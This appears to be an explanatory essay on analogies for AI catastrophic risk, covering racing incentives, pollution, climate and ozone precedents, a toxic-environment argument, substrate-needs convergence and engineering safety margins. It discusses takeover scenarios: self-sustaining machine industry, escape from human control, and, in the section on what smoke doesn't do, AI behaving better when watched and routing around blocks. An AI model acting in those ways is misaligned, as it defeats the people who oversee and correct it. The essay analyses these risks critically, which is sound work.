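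This explains why anyone would keep building something they call dangerous, a question audiences often ask. Each of the ten firms would welcome a rule that stopped all of them, since 0 is better than −10, but would deploy without one. Stuart Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies are in this position. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that each of them wants to "disarm" but can't do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. An executive who asks for regulation and then releases a new model may therefore be sincere, although this behavior doesn't prove it.

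A tax would solve the problem in this example. Each deployment costs the other nine firms 18 in total. If a firm had to pay a tax of 18 to deploy, it would lose 10 by deploying (10 − 2 − 18 = −10), so it wouldn't deploy. Carbon taxes work on the same principle. Both require a government with authority over all the firms and some way to measure the harm.

Now suppose that deploying still earns 10, but instead of the steady cost, each deployment has an independent 1% chance of ruining everyone, which costs each firm 200. A 1% chance of losing 200 is an average loss of 2, so each deployment is as harmful on average as before. If all ten firms deploy, the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and each firm's average result is about −9, close to the −10 of the first example.

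But −9 is an average, and no firm ever ends up with it. About nine times in ten, every firm finishes with 10 and probably decides that the people who worried were wrong. About one time in ten, every firm finishes with −190. In the first example, three deployments would cost each firm 6, a loss the firms could measure and might take as a reason to stop. In the second, there is a 97% chance that three deployments cause no damage to measure. If a regulator waits for evidence of damage before setting a tax, the first evidence may be a disaster that nobody survives.

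The total risk depends as much on the assumption of independence as on the 1% figure, and both are invented for the example. If the ten systems shared a design that was either fatal or harmless, the first deployment would carry the entire 1% risk, and the other nine would add nothing to it.

### Whether a larger catastrophe would deter anyone

Many listeners reply that the people who run AI companies don't want to die either. The second example partly supports this reply. Each firm's deployment adds about one percentage point to the chance of ruin. If a firm would lose more than roughly 1,000 from ruin, that added risk would outweigh its gain of 10, and it would hold back out of self-interest. If it would lose between 100 and 1,000, it would still deploy, even though the ten firms together would be worse off. Most people value their lives at far more than a year's profit, so one might expect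 any company to count extinction as a loss of more than 1,000.

Carlsmith, who set out the classic argument, gives two reasons for doubt. He notes that a single decision to deploy may not raise the risk much, as with emissions, and that many people have knowingly risked their lives for power, glory or an idea.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe may not affect the incentive to race. Tan models a race between two players in which the winner takes nearly everything. In simplified form, let V be the value of winning, p the chance that the winner's system causes a catastrophe, and D the harm the catastrophe does to each player. The winner can expect V − pD. The loser wins nothing but suffers the same catastrophe, so it can expect −pD. The difference is V regardless of D, so a worse catastrophe gives neither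 player a reason to let the other go first. Players may therefore deploy even when they expect a net loss. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that the region grows as D grows.

The result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy anyway. A firm that holds back in the ten-firm example makes everyone slightly safer, but a player who waits in Tan's race only changes who wins. Tan cites a 2025 paper in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first, and replies that the players in that paper choose before the race has started. So the listener who says that nobody would risk their own life may be right if companies can expect rivals to stop when they do, but otherwise fear of death may not slow companies down.

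### The fossil fuel industry as a misaligned machine

Russell has also used fossil fuels to explain misalignment, but in this version the industry stands for the AI itself, and society stands for the developer who chose the wrong objective. "Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system," he said in a Financial Times column that the NZ Herald republished. In his account, society set the industry a fixed objective, profit, and the industry pursued it so effectively that it outwitted the rest of humanity.

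Russell's version explains better than the ordinary one how a system can do what people told it to do and still harm them. It also includes resistance, because companies, unlike smoke, can lobby. Critch and Russell point out that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation. They think an AI industry could behave similarly but much faster.

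However, an oil company consists of people. They need a habitable planet, a court can send them to prison, and some of them leak documents. A listener may conclude that an AI system would face the same restraints. But much of the worry about AI, as Flint's argument suggested, is that it may be able to work without people inside it.

Russell's version can also make listeners look for someone to blame. Critch and Russell distinguish harm that nobody in particular is responsible for from "willful indifference", where the creators of a technology know about a harm and allow it for the sake of profit or influence. *The AI risk repository* (2024) compares AI developers with the fossil fuel industry in the second sense. Kristian Rönn, who worked on carbon accounting before moving to AI governance, prefers the first. He argues in Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025) that people should "hate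 the game" and not the players, because blaming a greedy executive leaves the competitive pressure in place. Both kinds of harm can occur in one industry, but they call for different responses, and an audience that has just heard about oil companies will probably assume willful indifference.

### Climate change as a warning about timing

The campaign group ControlAI recommends starting with something the listener already cares about, such as the environment. Its *Talking to friends and the public* suggests describing climate change as an existential threat that arose because people developed powerful technologies "without fully understanding their impact", then warning that with AI "we might not get a second chance to course-correct."

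This wording makes the subject familiar in two sentences, but a sceptic has two easy replies. Climate change does enormous harm, yet most people who study existential risk think it is unlikely to cause human extinction, so a sceptic can dispute the opening claim before AI is mentioned. Climate change is also an odd example of a problem that allows no second chance, because people have had many chances to correct course over several decades and have used some of them.

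Ignorance was only part of the problem. Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish chemist, calculated in 1896 how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide increased, but he misjudged what this would mean for people and later wrote that a warmer climate would be welcome. This may be a closer parallel to AI than plain ignorance, since AI researchers often agree on what a system can do but disagree about whether that is dangerous.

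Some people make a related argument by imagining that society had dealt with greenhouse gases in the nineteenth century. Some scientists could already see then how burning fossil fuels might change the climate, and far fewer people depended on them. By the 1960s, engines and power stations that burned fossil fuels were part of nearly everything people did, so any solution was going to be disruptive. People who make this argument say that AI is now at the earlier stage, when controls would be least disruptive.

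The timing argument shows that acting early is easier than acting late, but it doesn't settle how much of the technology to stop. A government that had banned coal in 1850 would also have given up much of the growth that paid for hospitals, schools and cheap food. The parallel with the nineteenth century is also getting weaker, because the industry that would build the dangerous systems already has many customers.

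### What smoke doesn't do

Unlike carbon dioxide, an AI system with agency and a misaligned goal might respond to attempts to control it, for example by behaving better while it is being watched or finding another route when one is blocked. That is why some researchers work on controlling the systems themselves. Someone who has heard only the pollution analogy will probably think that regulating companies is enough. That may be true for the kind of harm Critch describes, but not for a system that can get around the rules by itself.

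Smoke is also a by-product of generating electricity. Customers want the electricity, so a company can fit a filter or build a wind farm and still sell them the same thing. With an advanced AI system, customers pay for its ability to plan, do research and act without help, and that same ability may be what makes it dangerous. Alignment research is partly a search for the equivalent of a filter, which would remove the danger and keep the ability, and nobody knows yet whether it will succeed.

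Scientists can usually measure pollution. Instruments on a Hawaiian volcano have recorded the carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, and a government can tax emissions by the tonne. There is no comparable unit for misalignment. Governments could count the specialised chips that companies use to train large AI systems, and Rönn now runs a company that develops ways to track where those chips are. But this is like counting furnaces without being able to see the smoke, because governments would learn who could build a dangerous system but not whether anyone had.

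The chips also make AI easier to control than carbon. Rönn calls fossil fuels a very hard problem because they are everywhere in the world economy. By contrast, he says that more or less two companies design the chips needed for the most capable AI and a single Taiwanese manufacturer makes them, though China is working on its own supply. An audience that sees climate policy as a failure may take the comparison to mean that AI is hopeless too, which doesn't follow.

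The harm from pollution often depends on the amount, so each cut in a country's emissions reduces the damage. AI may be different, because a single system could be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if ten thousand harmless ones might never add up to one. The comparison fits better if the danger comes from a gradual build-up of automated companies. For explaining a sudden loss of control, another comparison would probably work better.

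### What ozone and leaded petrol can show

Governments have also succeeded in reducing some kinds of pollution. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, showed that chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed to limit these chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations has since joined. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

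This shows that rival countries can agree to restrict a profitable technology, but not that they are likely to do so for AI. As with advanced AI, a small number of companies made chlorofluorocarbons, but those companies could develop substitutes that did the same job. The closest equivalent in AI would be narrow systems that excel at one task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and many customers want more than that. Instruments also detected the ozone hole while there was still time to act. It is an open question whether there would be such a warning with AI, and Tan doubts that a smaller disaster would stop a race.

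Leaded petrol took much longer. It went on sale in 1923, and several workers who made the additive died the following year. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Critch and Russell make a similar point with lead in food, which can slowly damage people's mental health even when the amount in any one meal is too small to notice. Regulators now test food to keep lead levels low. Critch and Russell observe that the United States had no comparable regulator for algorithms when they wrote.

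Lead is a good precedent for AI harms that build up slowly, such as dependence or lost skills, because a late correction still helps everyone who comes afterwards. It offers little reassurance about the 1% chance of ruin, because society took almost a century to correct its mistake about lead.

All these precedents are subject to survivorship bias. Rönn observes that living things could never find themselves on a planet where life had already been wiped out. Similarly, the history of pollution can't include a pollutant that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to write about it. People have recovered from every environmental mistake so far, but they could say the same even if they had survived only by luck.

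### Other meanings of "AI pollution"

An audience told that AI is like pollution may already have heard the comparison used in another sense. Making Science Public's *Hunting for AI metaphors* found the comparison widespread among people who worry that false or worthless machine-written text is contaminating human knowledge. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, has compared such text to an oil spill in the information ecosystem. Rich Felker compared AI to the fossil fuel industry because he thinks AI seizes and burns written knowledge that people took a long time to build up. Someone can share these complaints about what AI does to information and still think that talk of extinction is absurd.

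AI also causes ordinary pollution, because data centres use a great deal of electricity. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans oppose building new data centres in the United States. A listener who hears "AI" and "climate change" in one sentence will naturally think of power stations.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists environmental harm and catastrophic risk as separate externalities. A speaker should separate them too, or the listener may decide that clean electricity would remove the catastrophic risk. The speaker can prevent this by saying that the comparison with pollution is about who bears the harm from side effects, and would apply even if every data centre ran on solar power.

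### Whether AI risk will become as partisan as climate change

Americans have long been sharply divided by party over climate change. Some people who work on AI risk fear that their subject will also become partisan, and that comparing it to climate change could speed this up.

Surveys show that Democrats, who used to be less worried about AI than Republicans, are now more worried. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports the share of each party, including independents who lean toward it, who say they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

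| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

The 7-point gap in 2026 is half as wide as the gap in 2021, when Republicans were the more worried party, so by this measure AI is less partisan than it used to be. But the recent movement came mostly from the ends of the political spectrum. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it hardly changed among moderates in both parties. One would expect this pattern early on if an issue were becoming partisan.

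Opinion of the companies has shifted in a similar way. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios notes that the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, which may explain more of the shift than any analogy does.

The size of the partisan gap on extinction depends on the question. In the poll that ABC News reported in October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) stresses how closely the two sides agree in a September Politico survey, which grouped people by their 2024 vote. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but adding those who saw a significant or moderate risk brings the totals to 61% on the right and 72% on the left. That 11-point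 gap is not much smaller than the 14-point gap on pausing AI development, which 44% of the right and 58% of the left supported.

AI still divides Americans less than most political subjects do. ScienceBlog reports a survey that asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump. The parties were 65 points apart on AI regulation, the smallest gap in the survey, and 75 points apart on immigration. Even the 65 points may overstate the disagreement about AI, because answers to a question about two politicians probably reflect loyalty as well as opinions on the issue.

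The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, including most people in both parties. They agreed less about environmental harm, which Democrats were more likely to consider very important. Explaining loss of control by comparing it to climate change therefore uses a subject that divides the parties to explain one on which they mostly agree.

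None of these polls tested what happens when people hear the comparison, so the danger is plausible but unproven. A speaker with a politically mixed audience can avoid it, and lose little, by talking about the ozone layer instead. That example also has polluters, bystanders and rules, and Ronald Reagan's administration signed the treaty to protect the ozone layer, which the US Senate approved with no votes against.

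## A toxic environment: machines that change the conditions for life

Critch and Russell's story about automated companies ends with the companies using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Nobody in the story wants people dead, but the companies don't need breathable air. Other explainers skip most of the economics and start near this ending. They argue that people can live only in a narrow range of temperatures, air and chemical conditions, while machines can work in a far wider range. They conclude that a large enough machine industry would make the planet unlivable unless somebody took care to prevent it.

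A car engine running in a closed garage works the same way on a small scale. The exhaust can kill a person without harming the car. The engine isn't malicious or clever, and it wasn't built to poison people.

### A narrow range

People pass out in air with less than about half the usual share of oxygen, and a rise of roughly six degrees in body temperature is usually fatal. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Critch discussed in his interview, adds that people need liquid water, air pressure, low radiation and digestible food. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people would need other machines to keep them alive.

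Nate Soares told a general audience on a podcast about energy and ecology that most objectives are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and that people wouldn't survive most transformations because they can live only in a narrow range of conditions (The Great Simplification, *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript*, 2025). He was describing AI systems that think 10,000 times faster than people and never eat. The host, Nate Hagens, pointed out that electricity is their food. His correction makes the argument clearer, because machines would change the planet mainly by meeting their own needs.

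*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* states the argument more carefully. It defines "prepotent" AI as technology that would change the Earth at least as much as people have, and that people couldn't stop or reverse even if they all agreed to try. It argues that most possible future states of the Earth would kill everyone, so deploying prepotent AI without any effort to make it safe would probably lead to one of those states.

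Disaster can be likely even if each route to it is unlikely, because there are many routes. Suppose people depend on 20 separate conditions, and a prepotent technology has an independent 5% chance of ruining each one. The chance that all 20 survive is 0.95²⁰, about 36%, so the chance of disaster is about 64%. As in the example of the ten firms, the 5% is invented and the result depends on the risks being independent.

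The comparison with possible states of the Earth is also weak because it treats the outcome as a random draw. *ARCHES* likens a prepotent system built without care to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But a machine industry would start from the Earth as it is and change some things much more than others. Similarly, almost every possible arrangement of a house's bricks is a heap of rubble, but renovation rarely turns a house into rubble. *ARCHES* accepts that enough care and coordination might keep conditions survivable, but says that nobody has a good enough theory to tell how much is needed. To make the argument stronger, an explainer has to say which conditions the machines would change and why they would change them so much.

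### Tallinn on land

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on existential risk, warned about self-sustaining AI in an interview recorded in April 2026 for the podcast Manifold. Such AI could build and improve its own infrastructure without human help. In his scenario, companies replace people wherever people slow things down. Robots build the data centres and later protect them, and the economy turns toward serving AI. Eventually data centres compete with farms for land. The farms lose because AI has no use for food, and people may starve.

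Tallinn says this scenario is probably not very likely, since it includes too many steps, but he offers it because it is fairly easy to understand. He also thinks people could prevent it, just as they have held back human cloning and limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

When people tell him that someone could always pull the plug, Tallinn answers that the world tried to pull the plug on COVID and the virus is still here. Both the virus and a self-sustaining industry can continue without anyone's permission. However, a data centre is a large building at a fixed location, so it is easier to find and shut down than an invisible virus that spreads through ordinary breathing. The comparison works best for software that can copy itself onto many computers, and less well for the mines and factories needed to make those computers.

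Years earlier, Tallinn told Edge that technology tends to be good for people because the market rewards companies for making things people want, and that this may stop working once technology is powerful enough. Land, for example, would still go to the highest bidder, but people who need it for food would be outbid.

Solar farms could crowd out food farms if energy use grew to only about eight times today's level. A solar farm yields very roughly 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland, so covering all of it would supply about 160 terawatts (TW, or trillions of watts). People use about 20 TW today. In practice, companies would probably build on deserts first, and nuclear power would need much less land.

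### How much heat would make the Earth too hot

Tallinn also told Edge that he would like to see more research like that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could start a runaway process that burned up the atmosphere. They could answer the question because it was mostly about physics. Some of the toxic-environment argument is also about physics, and heat is the easiest part to calculate.

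Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. At present this heat is tiny compared with sunlight. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1,361 watts per square metre, and the planet intercepts it over a disc of about 127.5 million square kilometres, so it receives about 174,000 TW. It reflects a little under 30% of this and absorbs about 122,000 TW. People use roughly 620 exajoules of energy a year, or about 20 TW.

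A warm object radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins. The Earth's surface averages about 15°C, or 288 kelvins. At 298 kelvins, 10 degrees warmer, the planet would give off (298/288)⁴ = 1.146 times as much heat as it does now. To stay at that temperature, it would need about 15% more heat than the 122,000 TW it takes in now. The extra heat is 0.146 × 122,000, or about 17,800 TW, roughly 900 times the power people use today.

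If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would multiply by about ten every century and reach that level in about 300 years. If it doubled every year, it would take about ten years, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

| Energy use compared with today | Warming from the heat alone | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.1°C | 101 | 3.3 |
| 100 times | 1.2°C | 203 | 6.6 |
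| 900 times | 10°C | 299 | 9.8 |
| 9,000 times | 73°C | 400 | 13.1 |

The formula ignores feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, for example, which traps more heat, so the real warming would probably be greater. Ten degrees of warming might not kill everyone, because some places near the poles would stay cool enough to survive in, but it would make large parts of the tropics deadly on hot, humid days. The heat from today's energy use warms the planet by only about a hundredth of a degree. A speaker who uses this example should explain that present-day climate change comes mostly from greenhouse gases, which trap the Sun's heat.

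The inputs are solid, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on unchecked growth. If energy use levelled off at ten times today's, the extra heat would hardly matter. Several rich countries use less energy than they did twenty years ago, although their economies have grown. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) points out that nobody knows what resources future intelligent machines will need, and that those needs could limit how far the machines spread. It adds that the machines could still become more capable. Similarly, when an ecosystem reaches its limits and stops producing more living matter, species that process more information often replace the earlier ones.

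How much the machines would heat the Earth also depends on where they get their energy. Solar panels on the ground add little heat because they mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. But to supply 17,800 TW, panels that turned a fifth of the light into electricity would have to cover nearly the whole planet, including the oceans, leaving people almost nowhere to live.

The faster industry grew, the less warning people would get. At 2.3% growth a year, the Earth would warm by about a degree roughly a century before it warmed by ten. If industry doubled every year, the gap would be about three years. Yearly doubling would be extraordinary for physical industry, though, since even solar power, which has spread remarkably fast, has taken two or three years to double. Heat also eventually harms computers, so anyone or anything running the industry would have its own reason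 to slow down, though perhaps too late for people.

### Substrate-needs convergence

The philosopher Forrest Landry argues that people couldn't stop machines from changing the planet in this way. He and Remmelt Ellen, who has explained the argument to other AI safety researchers, call it substrate-needs convergence. A system's substrate is its physical material, such as living cells or silicon and metal. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which introduces a series of posts on the theory, limits it to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient and persist over time. According to the theory, nobody could build such an ecosystem that is compatible with biological life, so the only way to be safe is not to build one.

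The argument has four steps.

1. Machines that sustain themselves have to replace their own parts, which means running mines, chemical plants and chip factories.
2. Those machines affect their surroundings in ways that no control system can fully predict or correct.
3. Some of the effects happen to help the parts that cause them to last longer or get copied. Such parts become more common, and their effects build up.
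4. Machines last best under conditions that differ from those people need, so the build-up eventually makes the Earth unlivable.

The first step is nearly true by definition, since parts wear out. The harder question is whether people would let machines become self-sufficient. Landry argues in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181* (2023) that they would, because companies and armies compete and most people are glad to hand over tedious work. He adds that chip factories already keep people away from the most delicate stages, where dust and moisture would ruin the product.

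Jim Rutt, the host, suggested keeping people involved in design and supply so that they could still turn the machines off. Landry agreed that this would work for a while, but he expects every such barrier to leak eventually. Each leak would make the machines a little less dependent on people, and the change would be too slow for anyone to notice. He compares people to a frog in gradually heated water. Real frogs tend to jump out when it gets uncomfortable, and people might too. Landry gives good reasons to expect leaks, but none for his claim that people will never repair them as fast as they appear.

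For the second step, Landry lists what a controller would have to do: observe what goes into a system, model what happens inside, predict what comes out, compare that with a safety standard, and prevent anything unsafe. He argues that each of these has limits. One of his main examples is Rice's theorem, the computer science result that, apart from trivial cases, no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. So no test could correctly sort every possible AI system into safe and unsafe.

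But the theorem covers *every possible* program, and developers choose which ones to build. Engineers have proved that some programs, including the core of an operating system, meet their specifications. Nobody can yet do this for a large AI system, or write a full specification of "safe for people", so Landry is right that perfect control is out of reach, but he still has to show that imperfect control wouldn't be enough.

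The third step is an evolutionary argument, which works even if the systems have no intentions. Rutt restated it with a population of 10,000 early AI systems in 2050, a few of which tend to expand. Suppose 100 of them increase their number by 20% a year, while the other 9,900 only replace themselves. By 2100 there would be about 910,000 of the expanding kind, or 99% of the total. This step is sound if the systems vary, copies inherit the differences, and nobody removes the ones that expand.

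Digital machines may not meet those conditions. A computer can copy a design exactly and check the copy against the original, which living cells can't do nearly as well. Supporters of the theory accept that error correction works very well for individual bits, but they reply that a learning system changes its own code all the time, and that the variants that survive will be the ones the checks can't detect. This could happen, as it does when bacteria become resistant to drugs, but the undetected changes wouldn't necessarily add up to a threat to life on the whole planet.

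The fourth step has the least support. Ellen writes in *The Control Problem* that AI hardware tolerates, and also "needs", a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can survive. But hardware that tolerates extreme conditions doesn't necessarily need them everywhere. Making chips does take furnaces at around 1,000°C, but the furnaces are enclosed, and heating one takes far less energy than heating a planet. Computers generally run better somewhere cool. The more convincing threat comes from the waste heat and chemicals that industry releases, and from the land and water it takes. The machines need only be indifferent to people to cause this kind of harm, but the speaker has to show that the amounts would be large enough.

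Landry also offers a general reason to expect harm. He defines toxicity as too much or too little of something, such as too much lead or too few minerals in a body. Living things recycle materials, while technology takes them from one place and leaves them in another, so he concludes that technology is toxic by nature and that general-purpose AI is the worst case. This description fits mines and landfills fairly well, but it fits sewage works and recycling plants badly, since people built those to recycle materials.

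### Objections and replies

An impossibility claim needs a proof, because a single possible exception would disprove it. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* summarises the theory without endorsing it, though its author reports becoming less sceptical while learning about it. The theory's fifth premise is that an AI would need control "strictly greater than the maximum degree of control available" to any system, but the post leaves the proof out of scope. A reader who asked for a link to a proof was told that people first had to understand the argument's overall shape, which had taken some careful readers several long calls.

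That is a reasonable request for patience, but it isn't a proof. A proof would have to define the two amounts of control in comparable terms, then show that one must exceed the other in every design. Without that, the theory may still describe a real danger, but it doesn't justify certainty. Landry himself puts the risk over the next thousand years at 99.99% or more.

Another reader objected that small errors needn't pile up, because engineers can add backups and run a system well below its limits. In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a defender of the theory replied by citing the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight despite the company's procedures and a regulator's oversight. The incident shows that controls can fail, but people found the fault and dealt with it, so it doesn't show that failures accumulate until nobody can correct them.

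Almost anything that can go wrong will go wrong in infinite time, so a proof that relied on infinite time would have little bearing on the next few centuries. In the same discussion, the post's author answered that the theory doesn't rely on infinite time, and Landry has estimated that extinction would take less than 500 years. But such an estimate requires rates, such as how often harmful variants appear and how quickly they spread, and nobody can measure these in an industry that doesn't exist.

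People could also build the machines to protect the habitats people need. A commenter on *The Control Problem* expects a well-aligned AI to keep steering the world toward good outcomes even after it escapes human control. Another reader went further, arguing that if people can work out that an aligned AI would eventually drift into killing everyone, the AI can too, and would shut itself down, much as a villager who learned he was turning into a werewolf might sacrifice himself to save his neighbours.

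Defenders reply that this assumes the AI would be aligned from the start and would stay aligned long enough to act. They also point out that people have a strong reason to notice when they poison the water, because they may have to drink it. Machines would lack this safeguard, since they could keep running after a similar mistake killed people. This is a good reason to expect protection to be harder than it sounds, but not to think it impossible. An AI that cared about people could monitor the air and water on their behalf, as a zookeeper checks the temperature of a tank he doesn't live in.

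A further objection is that machines could use the rest of the solar system. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* observes that machines can work in space and on Mars, so the toughness that lets them do without our air also lets them go elsewhere. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a space-based industry would lose almost nothing by sparing it, and even a slight concern for people might be enough to save them.

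But the first mines and factories would be on Earth, and they could do serious damage before much industry moved to space. Plentiful resources in space also wouldn't prevent a growing industry from using Earth's. Space makes the catastrophe easier to avoid, but somebody would still have to decide to avoid it, and if Landry is right, nobody would be choosing where the industry expanded. In that case, space wouldn't help unless something also stopped the growth on Earth.

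### What the image removes and what it adds

The toxic environment analogy doesn't require machines to be malicious or conscious. It doesn't require a sudden takeoff either, because Landry expects the change to take generations. A listener who finds robot armies silly can still accept that an industry might ruin a place it has no reason to look after.

The toxic environment analogy also seems to work without superintelligence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that a virus can kill a large animal just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, without being more intelligent than the animal. Landry told The Jim Rutt Show that the machines could be a tenth as smart as people, as long as they could maintain and reproduce themselves.

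The image assumes a self-sufficient machine industry, which doesn't exist and would be very hard to build. A virus takes its materials from the cell it infects, but a chip factory needs very pure chemicals, precise equipment and spare parts from many countries, along with people who can work out why something broke. Machines that could do all this without help would probably need close to human ability at many jobs. The audience may not have to imagine superintelligence, but they still have to imagine very capable AI and robots good enough to run the physical economy.

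The argument about AI also assumes that nobody stops the process. In a garage filling with exhaust, someone can usually turn off the engine or open the door in time. A listener who accepts that exhaust is deadly may not notice this extra assumption. Substrate-needs convergence is an incomplete attempt to prove that nobody could stop the process. A speaker who wants to use the image without relying on that theory can say that machines *could* make the Earth unlivable if they no longer depended on people and kept expanding.

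Stated that way, the toxic-environment analogy suggests a remedy that the pollution analogy doesn't, which is to keep AI dependent on people. Tallinn says he keeps repeating the request "no self-sustaining AI, please", and Rutt's idea of keeping people in the supply chain has the same aim. Governments would find this dependence easier to check than misalignment, because an inspector can see whether a mine or a chip factory still needs its workers.

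## Careful engineering: bridges, aircraft and rockets

Someone who compares AI to smoke or exhaust can easily sound as if they dislike technology. Comparisons with engineering avoid this because people want bridges and airliners, and also want them checked for safety.

In this analogy, the AI developer is the engineering firm, the AI system is the bridge, and tests before release are the load test. A regulator who can refuse a release is the inspector who can keep a bridge closed. A bridge can collapse without malice or consciousness, so the comparison doesn't require an AI system to have either. The comparison also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Builders have to show that a bridge is safe before it opens, so a speaker can ask for evidence that an AI system is safe without first proving that it is dangerous.

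The false inference is that engineers already know how to build advanced AI safely and only need somebody to make them do it.

### Answering the charge of Luddism

People who warn about AI are often compared to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, answered this charge in his 2018 TED talk (transcript on the subtitling site Amara) with the example of Apollo 11. The astronauts sat above tanks of explosive fuel and flew beyond the reach of any rescue, so NASA, he said, tried to work out beforehand every way the mission could fail. He called this safety engineering rather than scaremongering, and said it made the mission succeed.

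Tegmark also explained why AI needs more careful engineering than earlier inventions did. People invented the fire extinguisher after making mistakes with fire, and seat belts after making mistakes with cars. He thinks learning from mistakes is a poor strategy for nuclear weapons or for AI as capable as people, because there may be no second attempt.

Apollo is an awkward example of getting things right the first time. In January 1967, a fire killed three astronauts during a launch pad rehearsal. NASA then redesigned the spacecraft and flew four crewed missions before Apollo 11. A listener who knows this history might conclude that a well-run programme can survive an early disaster, which is nearly the opposite of Tegmark's point.

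A 2015 exchange in Washington gives some idea of how well the engineering comparison works on critics. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, held a panel that included Stuart Russell and Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reports that ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, accused some of the panelists of Luddism. Soares said he wasn't asking anyone to stop doing AI. He complained that billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable and very little into making them do what people want.

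According to ITIF (2015), Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should already be happening, and InsideSources reports that he supported funding it. But he objected to telling policymakers and the media that everyone could die. About six months later, ITIF gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse. This is only one case, but it suggests that the comparison can win support for safety work, while a speaker who also mentions extinction may still be called an alarmist.

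People who want AI development to stop can use the comparison too. Soares has since co-written a book that calls for a halt to the race toward superintelligence. An engineer who has seen no sound design for a bridge can say that nobody should build it yet without opposing bridges in general. But a speaker who wants a halt should say so, since an audience that has just heard praise for the Moon landings will probably expect a milder request.

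Russell prefers the bridge analogy to the rocket analogy. In a remark quoted in *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on, say, AI research?*, he says that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because "we just call it 'building bridges.'" He wants AI researchers to consider a system that harms people a bad system, just as a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) makes a related proposal for a new science of safety engineering.

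Russell's remark about bridges makes safety sound like part of the job rather than an added burden. However, civil engineers have centuries of experience and know exactly what failure looks like. Russell adds that aligning AI with what people want is a difficult unsolved problem, but listeners may remember the bridge longer than this caveat. Safety is also harder to define for AI. Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety*, an interview with the aviation researcher Mykel Kochenderfer, explains that the meaning of safety depends on the application and that aviation defines it physically. An AI system that advises millions of people can fail in many ways, few of them as obvious as a bridge collapse.

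### The safety factor

Engineers build things stronger than they expect to need. The *safety factor* is strength divided by expected load, so a cable that can hold 60 tonnes and is expected to carry 10 has a safety factor of 6.

Washington Roebling planned a safety factor of 6 for the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge. During construction, he discovered that a contractor had been supplying bad wire, much of which was already in place. He calculated that the cables would still be about five times as strong as necessary and made the contractor add some good wire. The margin protected the bridge from a fraud that Roebling hadn't foreseen.

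Safety margins also add weight. An airliner's structure usually has a safety factor of only 1.5, because a plane with margins as large as the Brooklyn Bridge's would be too heavy to fly.

Jaan Tallinn applied this idea to AI in the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021). He thinks people are only just clever enough to build superintelligence, and that a misaligned one is probably easier to build than an aligned one. People who can barely build one at all will probably build the easier, misaligned kind, so Tallinn wanted to increase the "margin of error" first. The host asked whether he meant decrease. Tallinn meant how much can fail before the whole system does, but most people think of a margin of error as the uncertainty in an opinion poll, which should be small, so "safety margin" would have been clearer.

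Tallinn's example of a margin was the calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could burn up the atmosphere. He recalled, with some doubt, that the scientists found a margin of about three. They could calculate it because it was a ratio of two amounts of energy, what the reaction would release and what the air would lose.

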